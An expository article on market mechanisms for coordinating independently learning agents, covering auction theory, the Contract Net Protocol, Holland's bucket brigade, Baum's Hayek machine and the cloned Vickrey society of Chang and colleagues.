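# Auctions and bargaining between independently learning agents

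## Separate learners, auctions and bargaining: the basic ideas

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents might be robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or traders in an electronic market. The simplest approach is to let every agent learn independently. Each one improves its behaviour from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. This needs no central controller, but independent learners interfere with one another, and an action that benefits one can harm the rest. Since about 1980, researchers have tried to solve this problem with auctions, contracts and bargaining, which people already use among themselves. In more recent systems, the agents also have to learn how to bid, what to offer and when to accept.

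### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, without being told which action is right. It observes its situation, acts, receives a number (the reward) and observes the new situation. Over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in total. Its policy, often a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the field as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty with delayed consequences. The delay causes much of the difficulty, because an action that lowers the reward now may lead to a larger reward twenty moves later.

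The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state and action hold everything that matters for what comes next. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps away counts for 7.29 now.

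Someone who knows the transition and reward functions can compute the best policy by dynamic programming, the classical method. Reinforcement learning, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains the difference, works from samples alone: a state, an action, the reward, the next state. Q-learning, a textbook algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and after each step it corrects the estimate a little:

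Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is a small learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. If a single agent keeps its estimates in a table, they converge to the true values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table, and Rawat warns that small implementation choices can then determine whether an algorithm converges or diverges.

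The guarantee also depends on a stationary environment. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that MDP theory makes this assumption, which rules out other agents that adapt. A Markov game drops the assumption. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions together. An MDP is a Markov game with a single agent. The game is fully cooperative when all agents receive the same reward, and zero-sum when one agent's gain is the other's loss. Most situations on roads, in warehouses and in markets fall between these two cases.

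With several agents, a policy can't be called best on its own, because how well it does depends on the other agents' policies. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

### Two robots, one doorway

Picture two robots, A and B, on opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for one. Roboticists use tests much like this. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) has one in which two robots must cross a corridor without room to pass, so each has to decide beforehand whether to enter, or else be ready to back out. In the doorway version each robot either goes or waits, with these rewards (A's first):

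| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −2, −2 | 3, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one robot goes and the other yields, and their payoffs total 4. In the third, each robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go, and each has an expected payoff of only 0.5. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't identify which equilibria are good or determine which robot should yield.

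Now let both learn. If B goes with probability p, going earns A 3 − 5p on average and waiting earns it p. Suppose both robots start out timid and go one time in five. Going is then worth 2 and waiting 0.2, so both learn to go. Once both go nine times in ten, going is worth −1.5 and waiting 0.9, so both learn to wait. Each robot has drawn the right lesson from data that the other robot's learning has already made obsolete. In symbols, the transition function that A faces is

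T_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where π_B is B's policy and the sum runs over B's actions b. The doorway's own rules T stay put, but T_A changes whenever B learns something. The field calls this non-stationarity.

The harm from non-stationarity varies. In the doorway, A may happen to go more often by chance, and both agents may settle into that habit. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, reports that independent learners may fail to converge except in some special settings, yet often perform acceptably in practice. Littman trained two Q-learners against each other for a million steps in a soccer game on a four-by-five grid, a procedure Littman calls "not mathematically justified". The resulting player won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze the player and trained a new opponent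 to beat it, and the player won no games. A variant that prepares for the worst possible opponent won 37.5% of its games against an opponent trained to beat it. The zero is not clean evidence about non-stationarity, because Littman attributes it largely to Q-learning settling on one fixed action per state, and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence.

Learning is even harder when rewards are late and shared. Suppose the warehouse gives both robots a reward of 10 when both parcels arrive, twenty steps after the doorway. B's waiting made the delivery possible, while A took a pointless detour on the way, but both receive the same 10, so the reward doesn't distinguish the useful wait from the detour. With γ = 0.9, the reward is also worth only about 1.2 when discounted back to the doorway. Working out which agent's action, at which step, deserves credit for a later reward is the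 problem of credit assignment. A learner that keeps values only for its own actions also can't separate the outcomes that depend on the other agent. If B goes half the time, A's estimate for going settles near 0.5, the average of 3 and −2, which matches neither possible outcome.

A third difficulty would remain even if learning worked perfectly. Suppose four more robots queue behind B. If A pushes in ahead of the five robots on the other side, it gains 3 and each of them loses 1. The group is 2 worse off, but A's reward includes only its own gain, so the better A learns, the more reliably it pushes in.

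A central controller could instead choose actions for all the robots, but it would need a reliable connection to each one and would have to choose among combinations of their actions. With six possible actions each, three robots have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. An independent learner chooses among only its own six actions regardless of fleet size, but in a larger fleet it must adapt to the changing behaviour of more learners.

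### The Contract Net Protocol

An early way to coordinate without a controller came from distributed computing. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a set of messages that the nodes of a network use to share out tasks. Any node can be the manager of a task it needs done and a contractor for a task it takes on, often both at once.

Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25, a manager, has plenty of processing power but no sensors. It broadcasts an announcement that gives a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (having a sensor and being in area A), the facts a bid should contain, and a deadline. Sensor nodes rank announcements by their distance from the manager that sent them. Each sends a bid to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors. The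 manager chooses bidders that together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sends each an award. Node 42's award names two of its three sensors. The chosen nodes, called contractors, then do the work and send a report, plus interim reports if the manager asked for them. A contractor may also split its task and announce the pieces itself.

Smith called this negotiation because it is local, information flows both ways, each party judges that information from its own standpoint, and both parties must choose to agree. However, the bids in the example describe the bidders and contain no prices. Smith leaves the user to program how nodes rank tasks and how managers rank bids for each type of task.

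Sandholm (1993) named the gap: the original work had no formal model of the bidding and awarding decisions, and its agents were totally cooperative. Sandholm's own system let the dispatch centres of different companies trade deliveries, and it took the bids from marginal cost. If f(T) is the cheapest cost of carrying out a set of deliveries T, a centre with current deliveries C prices an extra set D at

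f(C ∪ D) − f(C)

Suppose a centre's routes cost 100 without the extra delivery and 112 with it, so it bids 12. If the manager saves 20 by giving the delivery away, the award lowers total costs by 8. In practice, computing f exactly takes exponential time, so Sandholm used a quick approximation, and a centre may occasionally sign an unprofitable contract. A centre's true cost also depends on which of its other pending bids will win.

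A self-interested bidder that is paid its bid has reason to overstate its cost. A centre that bids its cost of 12 and receives 12 gains nothing from winning, so it should ask for more, say 15. But then a rival whose true cost is 14 can win with an honest bid, and the delivery goes to the centre with the higher cost. Smith's protocol specifies the messages, but not how a bidder should choose its bid or why it should report its cost truthfully. A bidder can learn what to bid, but whether that bid is honest depends on the payment rule, which is the subject of auction theory.

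### What the winner should pay

In the reverse case, the bidders are buyers, and one machine slot is for sale. It is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 3 to Cem. These amounts are their valuations, and each bidder knows only their own. All three submit sealed bids.

In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If Ann bids 10 she wins and gains nothing, so she should bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects from the others. Had she known Ben's valuation she would have bid just over 7. Without that knowledge she has to guess. Suppose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12, independently of one another, and her two rivals each bid two thirds of theirs. A bid of b then beats both with probability (b/8)², and Ann's expected gain is

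(10 − b)(b/8)²

which peaks at b = 6.67, two thirds of 10. Since the same sum gives everybody the same fraction, bidding two thirds is a Nash equilibrium. But it is an equilibrium for this number of bidders and this spread of valuations. When rivals change how they bid, Ann's best bid moves too, and for a learning agent that is the doorway problem again.

In a second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ann bids her valuation of 10, pays Ben's bid of 7 and gains 3. She should bid her real valuation because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she wins. Let m be the highest bid among her rivals. If m is below 10, any bid above m wins at the price m, and a bid below m forgoes a gain of 10 − m. If m is above 10, she can win only by paying more than the slot is worth to her. For example, if she shaded her bid to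 6, Ben would take the slot and she would gain nothing. If Ben exaggerated and bid 11, he would win, pay 10 and lose 3.

The argument does not depend on any assumption about what the rivals will bid. A truthful mechanism is a set of rules under which bidding one's real valuation is best whatever the others do, which is a stronger property than being a Nash equilibrium. This is useful for learners because an agent's best bid stays the same while the others experiment.

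It does not guarantee that learners will find that bid. The second-price auction also has odd equilibria. If Cem bids 20 and the others bid 0, Cem wins and pays nothing, and neither Ann nor Ben can gain by changing their bid alone, since outbidding him would cost 20. The argument also assumes that the valuation is fixed and known. When the item for sale is the right to make the next move in a shared task, its value depends on what later winners do with their moves, so a bidder's valuation may change as the others learn.

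### Several items at once

Now suppose there are two identical slots and each bidder wants one. Ann and Ben should get them. If each winner pays the next-highest bid, Ann pays 7 and Ben pays 3. But Ann can bid 6, drop to second place, and get an equally good slot for 3, so bidding her true value is no longer her best choice.

VCG payments, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, extend the second-price rule in a way that keeps it. Each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the others. Without Ann, Ben and Cem would hold the slots, worth 7 + 3 = 10 to them. With Ann there, the others get only Ben's 7. She pays the difference, 3. Without Ben, the others would get 10 + 3 = 13; with him they get 10; he too pays 3. In general, winner i pays

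(best total value for the others if i were absent) − (total value the others get now)

and with a single slot this comes to 7 − 0 = 7 for Ann, the second-price rule again.

*SPARCAS* (2019) applies a truthful payment scheme to robots at intersections, a larger version of the doorway problem. At each time step, the robots in or near an intersection share their positions, next moves and values, and the mechanism picks the joint move with the highest total value. It never lets more than m − 1 robots into an intersection with room for m, because a full intersection can deadlock. A trusted authority collects the payments and divides all of the money equally among the robots that were not at that intersection. The robots must already know their values, whereas a learning agent would first have to learn what a second's delay is worth.

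### Bargaining

An auction has fixed rules, usually many bidders, and a price determined by the bids. In bargaining, agents try to reach a joint agreement through offers and acceptances, and the outcome if they fail is known. That outcome strongly affects which deals are worth accepting. In the doorway example, if failed talks lead to the coin-tossing equilibrium, each robot gets 0.5. If A goes first, it gets 3 and B gets 1. A can therefore pay B up to 2.5 to go first, and both will still do at least as well as without a deal. A payment of 1 leaves each with 2. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing such gains, gives the same split.

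Within that range the robots' interests are opposed, and no rule sets the price. Each has a reason to hold out, or to pretend that failure would not hurt it much. Bargaining also needs some assurance that B will wait after taking the money. But it can handle agreements that are hard to auction, such as a joint plan with duties on both sides. The Contract Net uses announcements and bids, as in an auction, but both parties make the final choice, as in bargaining.

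### Three jobs

Any market among learning agents has three jobs, and a design can be judged by how well it does them. The first is to settle conflicts over resources. One agent has to get the doorway or the slot without a deadlock, and preferably not the agent that values it least.

Another approach is to align each agent's interest with the group's. The robot that gained 3 by pushing in while five others lost 1 each would learn to wait if it were charged 5 for doing so. VCG payments work this way, charging each agent for the harm it does to others. Payments can also reward agents for helping. In a bucket brigade, for instance, each acting agent pays its bid to the one that acted before it, so a late reward is passed back to the early moves that made it possible.

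Finally, auctions and bargaining must cope with growing numbers of agents. A thousand agents send a thousand bids to one auction, but they form 499,500 pairs that might want to bargain. Auctions can still overload agents. In Sandholm's delivery network, some centres received announcements faster than they could process them, until Sandholm made the bidders ignore older ones. Good incentives can also require a lot of computation. In an auction of many different items, calculating VCG payments requires finding the best allocation once with all bidders and then again for each winner, with that winner left out.

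## The Hayek machine: programs that buy the right to act

In the first markets that researchers built for learning programs, the programs bid for the right to act, that is, to make the next move in a shared task. Ann knew that the machine slot was worth 10 to her, but these programs had to learn what a move was worth from the money they paid and received.

### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland's classifier systems of the mid-1980s were probably the first market-based approach to reinforcement learning, according to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001). A classifier is an if-then rule. Its condition is a string of 0s, 1s and wildcards, and its action is another string, called a message. All the rules read a common list of messages, some of which come from the environment. Every rule whose condition matches a message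 makes a bid based on its strength, a number that serves as its money. The highest bidders put their own messages on the list for the next cycle and pay their bids to the rules whose messages they matched from the previous cycle. Some messages cause an action in the world, such as moving a robot one step. If the action is useful, an outside critic adds to the strength of the rules active at that moment. Bankrupt rules are removed and replaced by new ones with some starting money.

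Holland called this payment scheme the bucket brigade, and it was meant to solve credit assignment. A rule that fires long before the reward earns its living from the rule after it, which lives off the next one, and so on up to the rule that collects the payoff. For a simplified version in which one rule fires at a time, Sen and Weiss, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, give the update

S(i) ← (1 − α) S(i) + α [R + S(j)]

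Here S(i) is the strength of the rule that fired, R is any reward it received, j is the rule that fires next, and α is the fraction of its strength that each rule bids. This is close to Q-learning, but it uses the strength of the rule that actually fires next where Q-learning uses the discounted value of the best next action.

However, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) report in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that classifier systems rarely maintained stable chains of more than a few rules, and they blame missing ownership. Many of Holland's rules are active at once, and they usually share the reward. Suppose two rules finish a task that pays 12 and take 6 each. A third rule then starts firing at the same moment, and its interference lowers the payoff to 9, so each rule gets 3. The newcomer prospers because it receives 3 (less its bid) just for being active, while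 the two useful rules lose 3 each and the system as a whole earns less. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

Holland's scheme also did not require one agent's payment to equal another's receipt, so money could be created from nothing and cause inflation. Schmidhuber's 1987 PSALMs, a family of self-modifying bidding systems, were the first to enforce credit conservation, according to Kwee and colleagues, including Schmidhuber himself. Agents in these systems could still steal from one another.

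### Selling the whole world to one agent

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, proposed a market called the Hayek machine, based on a few property rules: everything has an owner, agents trade only if they choose to, and money is conserved when one agent pays another. To give everything an owner, the machine auctions the entire world to a single agent. Only that agent may act on the world, collect reward from it and resell it.

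In Hayek3, the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested most fully, an agent is a short program with a sum of money, its wealth. At each auction, every agent runs its program on a copy of the current world and estimates what the resulting state is worth. It bids that estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction, carries out its actions, keeps any reward, and receives the winning bid of the next auction. The previous winner can bid too, and if it wins it pays itself, so no other agent can force it to sell the right to act.

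In this example, which ignores taxes for now, three agents, P, Q and R, together make the moves that solve a puzzle, and the solved puzzle pays 12.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | Then receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 6 to the world | 8 from Q | 2 |
| 2 | Q | 8 to P | 11 from R | 3 |
| 3 | R | 11 to Q | 12 as reward | 1 |

P's payment leaves the economy because the first winner has no predecessor. The profits add up to 6, the reward of 12 minus P's payment. Only R receives the reward, but P also makes a profit because its move led to a state for which Q would pay 8.

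Suppose a copy of Q appears that makes the same moves but bids 10. It wins the second auction, still makes a profit of 1, and raises P's income from 8 to 10. Copies of P can then afford to bid more for the first move. Over many episodes, this competition passes the value of the reward back to the opening move, and the price of a state comes to estimate the reward that will follow from it. Agents that sabotage the work lose money. If agent X outbids Q with 9 and leaves a state for which nobody will pay more than 5, it loses 4 each time. Under Holland's rules, X might have survived on a share of the final payoff.

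The auction is first-price, so an agent that bids less than a state is worth keeps the difference until another agent outbids it. The design relies on new rivals, created by rich agents, to close that gap. In every auction, an agent with more than ten times a fixed sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives it that sum as starting capital. The copy later pays its creator a tenth of its profit plus a small constant. Every agent also pays a resource tax on each instruction it executes, which favours fast programs. In the best runs, the tax was a millionth of a unit of money per instruction. When an agent's wealth drops below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns what is left to its creator.

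The system starts with no money. A handwritten agent called Seed creates random programs for free until one of its descendants earns a reward. After that, each new agent starts with capital equal to the largest reward, which is enough to make any sensible bid.

Under these rules, bids must on average rise along a chain, because an agent goes broke if its successors bid less than it did. A human programmer would give urgent rules high bids so that they fire first. Baum and Durdanovic point out that many programs written that way would collapse as economies, even though their logic is sound.

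### Two hundred blocks

Their main test was a version of Blocks World, an old benchmark in artificial intelligence. This version has four stacks of coloured blocks. One is a template of height n, and the other three contain the same colours in a jumble. The learner moves one top block at a time among these three until the first of them matches the template, and then declares that it is done. It earns n for a correct copy and nothing if it declares too early or runs out of moves. With three colours, 200 blocks allow 3²⁰⁰ templates, roughly 10⁹⁵, which is too many for a table of values.

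The best run solved almost 90% of the 200-block problems after about a week of training on a 450 MHz Pentium 2. Hundreds of agents acted one after another, each making tens of moves, and the reward came only at the end. This chain was much longer than those of the mechanism's predecessor, which had trouble linking more than a few rules.

Baum and Durdanovic could also work out how the economy did it. Nearly all bids had the form

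A × NumCorrect + B

where NumCorrect counts the blocks, from the bottom up, that already match the template, and A and B are roughly constant for each agent. A few "cleaners" with a positive B win while the count is low, and they take wrong blocks off the stack. About a thousand "stackers" each propose a different shuffle. Because each bids on the state it would reach, the auction goes to the one that would add the most correct blocks. Once no stacker can improve matters, a "closer" wins and declares the task done. The method fails when the next block lies under five or ten others and no agent has a shuffle that digs it out.

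The experimenters gave the system a good deal of help, including NumCorrect as a ready-made instruction. Without it, the agents evolved an approximation and solved stacks of about 50. Adding an instruction that picks at random between two pieces of code let them discover the exact formula, but these runs were perhaps a hundred times slower and reached only 20 blocks in a week. The experimenters also started training with one-block problems and moved up a size when the economy solved more than 75% of problems at its current level and more than 30% at the next. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that an earlier Hayek solved Blocks World problems of any size, but with still more help, in the form of simple features and intermediate rewards. Hayek3 did without the intermediate rewards, but every agent could try its moves on a perfect copy of the world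 before bidding, which a Q-learner working from samples can't do.

Other learning methods got some of the same help and did much worse. A neural network that learned to estimate the value of states solved 4-block problems from raw input and 8-block problems with NumCorrect, even though the experimenters told it when the stack was correct. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs without a market, used the same programming language and was also told when the stack was correct. It solved 80% of 4-block problems and 30% of 5-block ones. Baum and Durdanovic ran most of these comparisons themselves. None of these learning methods got past 8 blocks. A planning program, which searches for the solution to one given problem, had already handled 100 blocks in eleven minutes, though in a simpler setting where every block started on the table.

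The market did less well on Rubik's cube. When rewarded for getting pieces right in a fixed order, it learned to place about 10 of the 20 movable pieces, which is the "half" of a scrambled cube in the paper's headline result. In another run, which rewarded only a complete solution, it solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. Every version stopped improving after a few days. The closer a cube is to completion, the longer the sequence of turns needed to make progress without undoing earlier work, and mutation was unlikely to find such a sequence in one go.

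The third task was Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. Across all its runs, Hayek solved 15 of the 40 puzzles. A typical run could solve about five, and the best run nine. Genetic programming solved none of the 40 in full. In one of Hayek's solutions to puzzle 20, the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The same agent won the last two auctions. It lost money on this puzzle because it had paid the previous agent 13.7, but it made a profit on others.

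### Breaking the rules

If property rights and conserved money account for these results, removing them should ruin the system. When Baum and Durdanovic let money into the economy from outside, for instance by giving new agents capital that no other agent had paid for, the agents learned to live off it and stopped cooperating on the task. Bugs in the code had the same effect more than once. When money left the economy too fast, through a resource tax above about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

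Baum and Durdanovic also tried a rule that some classifier researchers had recommended, drawing the auction's winner at random with probability proportional to its bid instead of always choosing the highest bidder. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on the cube. They attributed this to owners no longer being able to keep their property by outbidding the others.

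The result fits that explanation, but the proportional draw itself could also have caused it. When a thousand stackers make similar bids, the draw picks among them almost at random, so the economy can no longer select the best shuffle. Drawing a closer too early also ends the attempt without reward. Either effect could ruin a long chain even if ownership played no part. The runs with created and leaking money are better evidence for the economic explanation, although the paper describes them without giving scores.

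### Two other uses of bids

Hayek lets only one agent act at a time. That suits a puzzle, but in a warehouse it would leave all the robots but one idle. *Learning to Coordinate Actions in Multi-Agent-Systems* (Weiss, 1993) adapts the bucket brigade to agents that act simultaneously. Each agent sees only part of the world, and the action it wants to take may rule out another agent's.

In the simpler of two algorithms, ACE, each agent keeps an estimate E of how much each of its possible actions helps towards the goal, and bids a small, slightly randomised fraction of it. The highest bid wins and the system strikes out every action incompatible with it. The highest remaining bid wins next, and so on until no actions are left. The agents then carry out all the winning actions together. If n actions win in a round, the estimate for each changes by

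−(its own bid) + R/n + (sum of the next round's bids)/n

where R is the reward from outside. The second algorithm, AGE, collects bids on whole sets of compatible actions, so that an agent can value a move highly in one combination and not in another.

Weiss tested ACE and AGE on a small block-stacking task with at most four rounds per attempt. Random choice succeeded less than 6% of the time. Both methods did far better, with AGE ahead, and reached their best level after about 250 attempts. Neither reached the maximum reward, because agents with a partial view confused states that called for different actions. Acting in parallel cut the shortest solution to three rounds, from the five needed with one action per round. To get its advantage, AGE has to check combinations of actions, and their number rises quickly with the number of agents. Dowell and Stephens, who tried to reduce this work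 in *MAGE*, note that three agents with three actions each already produce 27 combinations.

Both algorithms split rewards equally among simultaneous actions, which Baum and Durdanovic objected to in Holland's system. A useless action gets the same share as the good ones it is compatible with. Weiss assumed that all agents work for the group, and freeloaders can do little damage in four rounds, so we can't tell from the experiment whether equal shares would still work in a long chain.

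Bids can also determine where one agent's job ends and another's begins. In *Multi-agent reinforcement learning with bidding for automatic segmentation of action sequences*, Sun and Sessions (2000) let several learning modules bid based on the rewards they had received during the task. The bidding divides a long sequence of actions into segments and distributes them among the modules, without a preset division.

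Such a division can make up for missing memory, which was one of its purposes in Sun and Sessions's companion article, *Self-segmentation of sequences*. In an example from Kwee and colleagues, the way to the station is left at the first traffic light and right at the second. A module without memory can't tell the lights apart. If one module handles the first turn and another takes over afterwards, each needs only one rule for traffic lights. Sun and Sessions claimed only that their first experiments showed promise.

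### A stubborn replication and a missing proof

Kwee and colleagues instead gave a Hayek machine an explicit memory, a single bit that the agents could read and write. They tested it in a tiny maze with food in the middle and a starting point on either side. On the way to the food, the agents pass one of two spots that look identical, but the correct move is east at one and west at the other. After about 1,000 attempts, the economy had settled on eight agents, having at times grown to 1,000 or more. Some of them set the bit before the ambiguous spot, and others read it there and moved in the correct direction. All bids had converged to 100, the exact value of the reward, as expected from the argument about competition. The solution was slightly wasteful, because on one route an agent set the bit to 1 and another set it back to 0.

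Kwee and colleagues had less success with Blocks World. They had rebuilt Hayek4, a successor to Hayek3 with a more powerful programming language, for which Baum and Durdanovic had reported a set of five rules that solves stacks of any height. When Kwee and colleagues entered those five rules by hand, the system built stacks of 30 within 1,000 attempts. When it had to find its own rules, it didn't get past about five blocks. They concluded that keeping Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art", whereas Baum and Durdanovic had described its behaviour as largely robust to changes in the settings. The rebuilt version differed in several details, including a fixed reward and a limit of one rule per agent, so its results don't refute the original ones. They do suggest that the property rules are not enough on their own and that a good deal depends on tuning.

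Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Baum's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (1998; abstract reproduced by a reading group, the Emergent Epistemology Salon, 2007) offers a result modelled on the first theorem of welfare economics. That theorem says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Baum's result covers rational agents, even ones with limited computing power, but Hayek's agents start as random code. For them, Baum had only a conjecture and two working programs.

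A rational agent makes only profitable trades, but to recognise one it must know what the next winner will pay, which is what the agents are trying to learn. The argument also considers new agents one at a time. Among rational agents, a new one can earn money only by raising the system's total income. But an improvement that needs two new agents at once, such as an odd opening move and the follow-up that makes it profitable, may never get started, because each would lose money without the other. The economy can therefore get stuck on a mediocre solution. In a first-price auction, agents also have no reason to bid the true worth of a state unless competition forces them to. A later proof for markets of learning modules uses second-price auctions instead.

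## Second-price auctions between learning modules: the cloned Vickrey society

Baum had only a conjecture about agents that must learn what to bid. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) started from the best policy for the whole system and looked for auction rules under which modules that bid only for their own profit would produce it. They knew of no earlier bidding scheme proven to do this. An older proof covers learning rules similar to the bucket brigade, but it leaves out the competition between agents that makes the problem hard.

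### Modules and local auctions

Chang and colleagues call each module a primitive. A primitive consists of a transformation, which turns one state into another (for example, by moving a robot one cell to the left), and a bidding policy, which sets a bid for the right to apply that transformation based on the current state. Only the bidding policy learns. A society is a set of primitives. As in the Hayek machine, they bid for each state in turn, here in a "local auction", and the winner resells the state it produces.

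From the outside, the society looks like a single agent in an MDP whose actions are "let module 1 act", "let module 2 act" and so on. The optimal societal Q-value, Q\*(s, i), is the expected discounted reward if module i acts in state s and the best available module acts at every later step. In a blog post about the work, Chang and Kaushik (2020) compare ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts every parameter to optimize one objective, to a command economy, and their society to a market.

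The design is simpler than the Hayek machine. The modules have no wealth that could run out, the system doesn't breed new ones, and they bid without first trying their move on a copy of the world.

### From selfish bids to the best policy

If every module bids its Q\*, the highest bidder is always the module whose action is best, and the society follows the optimal policy. Baum had already observed this informally, but had not explained why a selfish module would bid that amount.

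If winning the auction at s were worth exactly Q\*(s, i) to module i, the second-price rule would make that value the module's best bid, whatever the others do. But anyone who could tell each module its Q\* would already have solved the task.

Chang and colleagues therefore replaced the unknown value with income that the module can observe. The winner collects the reward for its action plus the discounted winning bid in the next auction, and pays the second-highest bid in its own:

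U_i(s_t) = r(s_t, i) + γ max_k b_k(s_{t+1}) − max_{j≠i} b_j(s_t)

Here b_k(s) is module k's bid in state s, and a losing module gets 0. If all other modules bid their Q\*, now and at later steps, the first two terms have expected value Q\*(s_t, i), by the definition of Q\*. Module i can then do no better than bid Q\* as well, so these bids form a Nash equilibrium.

This result is weaker than dominance because the value of a state to one module depends on what later winners will pay for the state it produces. If they bid too little for a good state, an earlier module that honestly bids its expected income will also bid too little, and the second-price rule doesn't correct the mistake.

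For tasks with a fixed last step, Chang and colleagues proved a stronger result, that only the Q\* bids survive repeated elimination of dominated strategies. No one buys the state after the last step, so the winner's income is just its reward, and bidding that reward is dominant. This determines what modules one step earlier can expect from a sale, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. The modules in the experiments instead adjust their bids by trial and error, and the proof doesn't show that this process reaches the Q\* bids.

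### Why each module needs a clone

The formula also credits a module with the next winner's bid, although that winner pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose module A has just produced a state in which B can earn 10 and C can earn 4, and ignore discounting. If both bid truthfully, B wins and pays 4, but the formula credits A with 10, including 6 units that nobody paid. If B bid 100, it would still pay only 4, but A's credit would rise to 100. A would then be willing to pay far more than 10 for the chance to produce this state, and the society would pursue a state that returns only 10. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

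Crediting A with the 4 that B actually pays would make credits equal payments, but it would undervalue the state A produces. Suppose a rival of A can produce a different state, in which two modules could each earn 6. The rival would receive 6 and could outbid A, and the society would then earn 6 instead of 10.

The paper's solution is to put at least two copies of every module into the society. B and its clone can both earn 10 and both bid 10, so the second-highest bid is also 10, and B pays A that amount. The paper's main theorem is that every module bidding its Q\* is a Nash equilibrium in a "cloned Vickrey society", and that at this equilibrium the winner pays exactly what it bid.

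Chang and colleagues also wanted clones to protect the society from odd equilibria of second-price auctions, such as one where a module bids 100 for something worth 1 to it while a module that values it at 2 bids 0. A clone doesn't remove this equilibrium, because the clone could bid 0 too. In the main experiments, however, both copies used the same bidding network. If both bid about 100 for something worth 1, the winner loses about 99 each time, which pushes the network strongly toward lower bids. Chang and colleagues also tried separate networks for the two copies and found little difference in the society's performance.

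### Three payment rules

In the experiments, each bidding network produced a probability distribution over bids between 0 and 1, from which the module drew its bid. Chang and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes choices more likely if they turned out better than expected. Even clones draw different bids, so the two highest bids usually differ during training. Chang and colleagues compared three ways of handling this gap.

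| Rule | Previous winner receives | Current winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | highest bid | highest bid |
| Vickrey | highest bid | second-highest bid |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | second-highest bid | second-highest bid |

With clones at the ideal equilibrium, all three rules are equivalent. Away from that equilibrium, the bucket brigade encourages modules to bid less than a state is worth, the Vickrey rule creates money, and the credit-conserving rule may pass too little back.

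The first test, Market Bandit, had a single state and four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A random selection of modules sat out each round, so that even the weaker ones sometimes won and learned their value. The cloned Vickrey society bid closer to the true values and chose better actions than first-price and Vickrey societies without clones, and than modules that learned from the reward alone and paid nothing.

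This test has only one step, so it can't show whether money flows back properly, but the Chain environment can. Chain is a row of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end, and an episode stops after 20 moves. Without clones, bids under the bucket brigade sank almost to 0 because each winner had a reason to pay as little as possible. Bids under the credit-conserving rule also sank almost to 0, because each winner passed back only the runner-up's bid and the value shrank at every step away from the goal. The plain Vickrey rule kept bids close to the right level, but even with clones it produced bubbles, with the module for moving left outbidding the one for moving right. None of the societies without clones found the best policy, and the credit-conserving society with clones learned fastest.

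The plain Vickrey payment, the rule in the theorem, did not work best. It is safe if clones bid identically, but the modules need randomness to explore, which makes the clones' bids differ.

A third environment, Duality, shows why the credit-conserving rule needs clones. In state s₁, module 0 earns 0.5 and moves the society to s₀, while module 1 earns 0.3 and stays in s₁. In s₀, module 1 earns 0.5 and returns to s₁, but module 0 leads into a trap with endless negative rewards. The best policy alternates between the two states and earns 0.5 per step.

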